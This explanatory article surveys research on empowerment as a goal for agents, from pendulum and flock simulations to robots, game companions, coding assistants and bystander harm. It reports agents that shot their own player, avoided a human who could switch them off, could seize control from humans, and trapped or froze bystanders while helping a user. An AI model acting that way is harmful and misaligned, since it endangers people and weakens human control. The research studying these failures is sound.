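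When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger agent usually raised its own pendulum and kept it up, while the tendon held the weaker agent's pendulum down. When the agents were about equally strong, both pendulums could rise together. Shah and colleagues call this cooperation. It gives both agents high empowerment, but usually less than a dominant agent has. Neither agent was trying to help the other, so it looks more like a balance of power, which disappears when one agent becomes strong enough to dominate.

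The researchers then made the right-hand agent altruistic, so that it acted to increase the empowerment of the left-hand agent, which remained egoistic. The left pendulum now rose across a much wider range of motor strengths, including some that had been too low when both agents were egoistic. The stronger the helper, the weaker the left-hand agent could be and still get upright, whereas a strong egoistic partner had held a weak agent down.

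### A flock that splits in two

Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents, using a model that Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published in 1995. Each agent moves at a constant speed and tends to turn towards the average direction of its neighbours. Left to itself, such a flock soon moves in a single direction. The agents' average empowerment falls as they align, because each has less and less control over its heading.

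Shah and colleagues then let each agent, with a sensor for its own heading, also steer to increase its empowerment. The flock no longer settled on one direction. Over 200 simulated seconds, agents that had started with random headings gathered first into thin strands and then into a single band, with two streams moving in opposite directions. Their average empowerment stayed well above that of the ordinary flock. The standard measure of alignment is 1 when all agents head the same way and 0 when their headings cancel out. It stayed near 0, as it would in a disordered flock, even though this flock was highly organised.

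Other agents that keep their options open have produced the opposite result. Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, simulated agents with a simple eye of 40 sensors, each registering whether other agents fill most of its part of the view. At every step, an agent chooses the move that leads to the largest number of different views over the next few steps, assuming that all the others will keep going straight. Groups of 50 stayed together and moved in almost the same direction, with an alignment of about 0.98.

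Both kinds of agent prefer futures with many possibilities, but they count different kinds of possibility. An agent that wants varied views needs others nearby, and it can keep them nearby by travelling with them. An agent that wants control over its own heading loses some of that control when its neighbours all pull it the same way. Shah and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that the choice of sensor matters, but nobody has yet changed only the sensor, and the models also differ in other ways. Vicsek's model has a built-in pull towards alignment. Charlesworth and Turner's has none, and its flocks could break up if the agents started too far apart or facing in very different directions.

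In a final simulation, 99 altruistic agents served one egoistic "leader". The leader's empowerment rose, and the others lined up with one another while the leader moved in the opposite direction. This is probably because the leader was in much the same position as an upright pendulum. The flock's pull towards alignment dampens small turns by an agent moving with its neighbours but amplifies them for an agent moving against them. The 99 helpers gave up much of their freedom of direction to create this situation for the leader, and the altruistic policy does not weigh their loss against the leader's gain.

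None of these agents had a task. Shah and colleagues suggest that groups with high empowerment would be especially easy to steer towards a goal, much as one ant that knows the way can redirect a whole group carrying a load. For future work, they propose testing this with a controller that first raises the group's empowerment and then directs it to a goal.

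## Robots and companions that act for another's empowerment

The altruistic pendulum agent and the flock's 99 helpers acted to raise another agent's empowerment. This aim differs from raising one's own empowerment or gaining influence over someone else. Suppose a guard controls the only door to a prisoner's cell. The guard could raise their own empowerment by getting keys to more rooms. The guard also has 1 bit of influence over the prisoner, who sees the door either open or stay shut. The prisoner cannot affect the door, so they have 0 bits of empowerment over their location. Handing over the key would give the prisoner 1 bit, the choice to stay or leave, and would end the guard's control.

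The guard's influence is an example of transfer empowerment, the channel capacity from one agent's actions to another agent's later sensor readings. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) trained agents with a related reward, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe as the mutual information between one agent's actions and another's. This reward measures the influence an agent actually has, whereas transfer empowerment measures the influence it could have. Neither measures whether the influence is welcome. For example, a robber who can make people hand over their wallets has influence over them but leaves them with fewer options.

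### An alternative to Asimov's laws

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed using empowerment to guide robots that work around people. Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to keep humans from harm, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani agree with the laws' general aims but point out that words such as "harm" are ambiguous even to human lawyers. Switching a robot off whenever someone comes near would not always protect people either. The University of Hertfordshire's *New ethical standards for robots* gives the example of a care robot that might need to catch an elderly person who is about to fall.

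They matched each aim to a channel capacity:

| Measure | Whose actions | Whose later sensor readings | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot empowerment | Robot's | Robot's | Self-preservation |
| Human empowerment | Human's | Human's | Protecting the human |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Human's | Robot's | Responding to the human |

In every case the robot chooses only its own actions, and the measures differ in how they score the resulting situations. A dead or paralysed person has no empowerment, so a robot that maximises human empowerment has a reason to prevent death and disabling injury without needing a definition of harm. It has no such reason to prevent an injury that hurts but leaves a person's options intact.

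Salge and Polani tested the measures in simple two-dimensional simulations with one human and one robot, calculating how each measure depended on the robot's position. In one scenario, a laser blocked the human's way but was harmless to the robot. Human empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam and let the human pass, but only if the human was close enough to cross the laser within the time horizon. Human empowerment was low when the robot stood right beside the human, because the robot got in the way. When the robot was far away, its position made no difference.

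In another scenario, a safety mechanism switched the robot off whenever the human came within a fixed distance. The robot's own empowerment fell to zero there, so a robot that maximised only this measure would keep away from people. Maximising transfer empowerment would instead draw it towards them, because that measure was higher in a ring around the human at the shutdown distance, where the human could stop the robot by stepping towards it. The researchers then programmed the robot to copy the human's movements whenever it could see the human. Transfer empowerment became high across most of the area where the robot had a clear view, because the human could now steer it from a distance. A person could learn to direct such a robot with gestures, although this is still far from giving it orders.

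The direction of transfer matters because control over something two agents share is limited. In the shutdown scenario, the human gained control over the robot's position exactly where the robot lost it. If the robot instead maximised the influence of its own actions on the human's sensors, it would have an incentive to take control away from the human.

In the news release *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* (2017), Polani explained that the researchers wanted the robot to "see the world through the eyes of the human" it deals with. Keeping that person safe then means acting to increase their empowerment. Salge added: "We don't want to be oppressively protected by robots". Another release, *Generic, situation-aware guidelines to help robots co-exist successfully alongside humans* (2017), quotes Polani more cautiously, as saying that several goals of Asimov's laws "might be addressable"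 with empowerment. The 2017 paper, which is more cautious still, treats safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to a robot's main job, and Salge and Polani say they do not offer a complete account of ethical behaviour.

They also left open how to combine the measures. A robot that considered its own survival only when two actions were exactly equal for the human would almost never consider it, because the actions nearly always differ slightly. It might let every robot on Earth be destroyed to spare one person a scratch. Salge and Polani suggest that a robot maximising human empowerment alone would avoid this if it planned far enough ahead, since people would have fewer options later without robots to help them. They did not test this conjecture.

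### A companion in a computer game

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, had already combined three such measures to control a companion in a computer game. (An NPC is a non-player character, one that the software controls.) Their rule, coupled empowerment maximisation, chooses the action a with the highest value of

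w₁ P(a) + w₂ T(a) + w₃ C(a)

where P is the player's expected empowerment after the action, C is the companion's, and T is the expected transfer empowerment from the companion's actions to the player's sensors. Transfer therefore runs in the opposite direction to the one Salge and Polani recommended a year later. The weights were 0.5 for the player, 0.3 for transfer and 0.2 for the companion, which the researchers found by experimenting. Each empowerment value looked two of the agent's own moves ahead.

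For example, suppose an enemy is about to kill the player. If the companion shoots the enemy, the player will have 3 bits of empowerment, the companion will have 2, and transfer will be 1 bit, so the score is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.2. If the companion runs away, it will have 3 bits, but the player will die and the other two values will be 0, so the score is 0.6. The companion therefore shoots the enemy, since that action has the higher score.

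The game was a simple dungeon with rooms, corridors and enemies, in which characters took turns to move, shoot or wait. The companion shot enemies that threatened the player, even when they posed no danger to itself. It followed the player through a narrow corridor, though it would have avoided the corridor's limited moves if it had maximised only its own empowerment. It tended to stay diagonally beside the player, close enough to help without blocking the way. When enemies threatened both characters and the player could survive a hit, the companion saved itself first and then killed the player's attacker. It sacrificed itself when the next hit would have killed the player.

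The plain rule had two serious faults. A game character with one health point left can usually do everything that a healthy one can, so losing health did not reduce the player's empowerment until death was within the two-step lookahead. The companion therefore ignored injuries. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge recalled that it sometimes even shot the player, because doing so made no difference to its calculation. The researchers fixed this by making a character's actions less reliable as its health fell, so that every injury reduced the player's empowerment. With 5 health points out of 10, for example, an action works half the time and otherwise has the same result as waiting.

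The companion also kept out of the player's line of fire, because its model of the player treated all actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. Guckelsberger and colleagues added a "trust" assumption, which removed any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. They consider this assumption essential to supportive behaviour, whereas a longer lookahead could replace the change to health. Both changes add knowledge about injury and friendship that the formula does not contain.

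The researchers evaluated the companion qualitatively by designing a few situations, watching what it did and using the empowerment values to explain its behaviour. They did not compare it with other companions or ask people to play alongside it.

Work published in 2018 reversed the rule by having a character minimise the player's empowerment. The character became an adversary, and it found new ways to obstruct the player when the level, the game's mechanics or its own abilities changed. This evaluation was also exploratory and qualitative. Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues had already considered both helpful and harmful uses in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*. Both are possible because an agent can use the same calculation to increase or reduce another's options.

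### Helping without inferring goals

A helper usually has to infer what a person wants, often from their actions, and it may get this wrong. If it instead raises the person's empowerment, it can be useful before it knows the goal, and the person still decides what to do. Du, Tiomkin, Polani and colleagues (2020) developed this idea in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*. Calculating channel capacity was too slow, so they estimated how widely outcomes would vary if actions were random. They added this estimate to an assistant's ordinary reward and demonstrated the method in a study of people steering a simulated lunar lander.

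In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) used a neural network to estimate a person's "effective empowerment", the mutual information between the person's actions and future states, given how that person actually behaves. Empowerment is the maximum of this information over all the ways the person could behave. A person who has four actions that lead to different states, but always takes the same one, has 2 bits of empowerment and 0 bits of effective empowerment. The paper's assistant outperformed earlier empowerment methods on simulated tasks, and the approach also worked in Overcooked, a game in which players share a kitchen.

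In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. They reasoned that a programmer makes few real choices when typing predictable text, so the assistant should write that text and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. To create training examples, they took existing programs and used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was. They kept the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.3, multiplying them in turn gives continuation probabilities of 0.9, 0.86, 0.85 and 0.25. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

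In tests with another language model playing the programmer, the method raised the share of problems solved by an average of 192% over an assistant trained on ordinary continuations. Ellis and colleagues also ran a double-blind study in which 18 people used both their assistant and an untrained one that could suggest at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time:

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
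|---|---|---|
| Participants who would prefer to use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 44 | 82 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

These results favour an assistant that stops early, but they are weaker evidence for empowerment itself. The method uses the unpredictability of the text as a rough upper limit on effective empowerment, and never measures how much a programmer's choices affect the finished program. People may also have preferred the trained assistant because it interrupted them less and made shorter suggestions. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, which differ from most everyday programming.

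### When a person does not want more options

A pilot who wants to land has fewer options near the ground than high in the air, so an assistant that only maximised the pilot's empowerment might resist the landing. One solution is to use empowerment alongside a task, as Du and colleagues did. Another is to look further ahead, since a fence at the top of a cliff removes an option now but can protect many later ones. Neither solution helps if the extra options are useless to the person. By Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' argument, for example, an assistant could prefer a control panel with a thousand settings that the person has no use for.

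The same paper shows when empowerment does track a person's power, meaning their ability to achieve whatever goal they might have. It introduces "goal revelation", the mutual information between a person's goal and what then happens. Someone who can reliably achieve any of four separate goals must be able to produce at least four distinguishable outcomes, which takes 2 bits of goal revelation and therefore at least 2 bits of empowerment. Low empowerment therefore shows that a person cannot reliably achieve many different goals, but high empowerment does not guarantee that they can.

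Empowerment also does not depend on whether controls do what a person expects. If someone swapped a car's brake and accelerator, the driver's empowerment would stay the same, since the pedals would still produce the same set of outcomes. But until the driver learned the new arrangement, trying to stop would speed the car up.

Empowerment tracks power better when every outcome is a possible goal and nobody has scrambled the controls. Under these conditions, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and compared empowerment with a score that rises with the person's ability to achieve goals. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship, so even here empowerment is only an approximate guide to which states give a person the most power.

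*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes directly measuring how well people can attain a wide range of possible goals. The measure accounts for what they know, what they expect others to do and their limited rationality. It would not reward useless settings on a control panel, and the assistant would not have to guess someone's current goal. However, it requires a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one, so it loses some of the simplicity that made empowerment attractive.

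### Choosing the sensor and the horizon

The choice of sensor and horizon matters more when a robot acts for someone else. If its model of a person includes only their position, the robot will protect their freedom of movement but ignore, for instance, their ability to speak or see. With a short horizon, it may stop a bullet or a fall but also resist a restriction that would benefit the person years later. Salge and Polani compare such restrictions to environmental laws, which limit people's actions now in order to prevent long-term damage.

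They reply that a designer can specify which abilities are worth protecting by choosing the sensors, and that the formula allows a long horizon. Both replies are correct, but they leave much of the work to the designer. A robot must also recognise a person and know what that person can do and perceive. Salge said in the Quanta interview that the main obstacle to using the method on real robots was calculating the channel capacity far ahead in a rich environment.

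### Helping one person at another's expense

Suppose a robot serves Ana, who shares a workshop with Ben. The robot can move a heavy block to raise Ana's empowerment from 1 bit (two options) to 2 bits (four options), but the block will then trap Ben and reduce his from 2 bits to 0 (one option). A robot that considers only Ana's empowerment will move the block. If it added up both people's empowerment, it would leave the block alone, because moving it would lower the total from 3 bits to 2.

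In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in simulations on a five-by-five grid. An assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued its own goals. The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's effective empowerment over three steps, and others to infer and serve the user's goal. They counted a layout as harmful if the trained assistant left the bystander with less effective empowerment than an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of harmful layouts out of 100 for each set of abilities.

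| What the assistant could do | Trained on empowerment | Trained on inferred goals |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants had no instruction to harm anyone. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal itself. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would not have helped the user. Training for empowerment did significantly less harm than training to serve an inferred goal, but only for the two most capable assistants; the other differences were not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues suggest that assistants serving an inferred goal froze the bystander to stop it interfering. Freezing it offered less advantage under empowerment, because that calculation already assumed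 the bystander would move at random. These percentages show how often bystanders lost influence, not how much.

One remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues gave the two equal weight in 106 layouts where an assistant trained on the user's empowerment had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment increased in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user achieved fewer goals. The assistant also had to know what actions the bystander could take, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

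Equal weights would not always protect Ben, either. If moving the block raised Ana's empowerment from 1 bit to 4, the total would rise from 3 bits to 4, so the robot would trap him. A designer could forbid any action that leaves someone below a minimum level of empowerment, but would then have to decide where to set that minimum and how much help for Ana to give up to maintain it.
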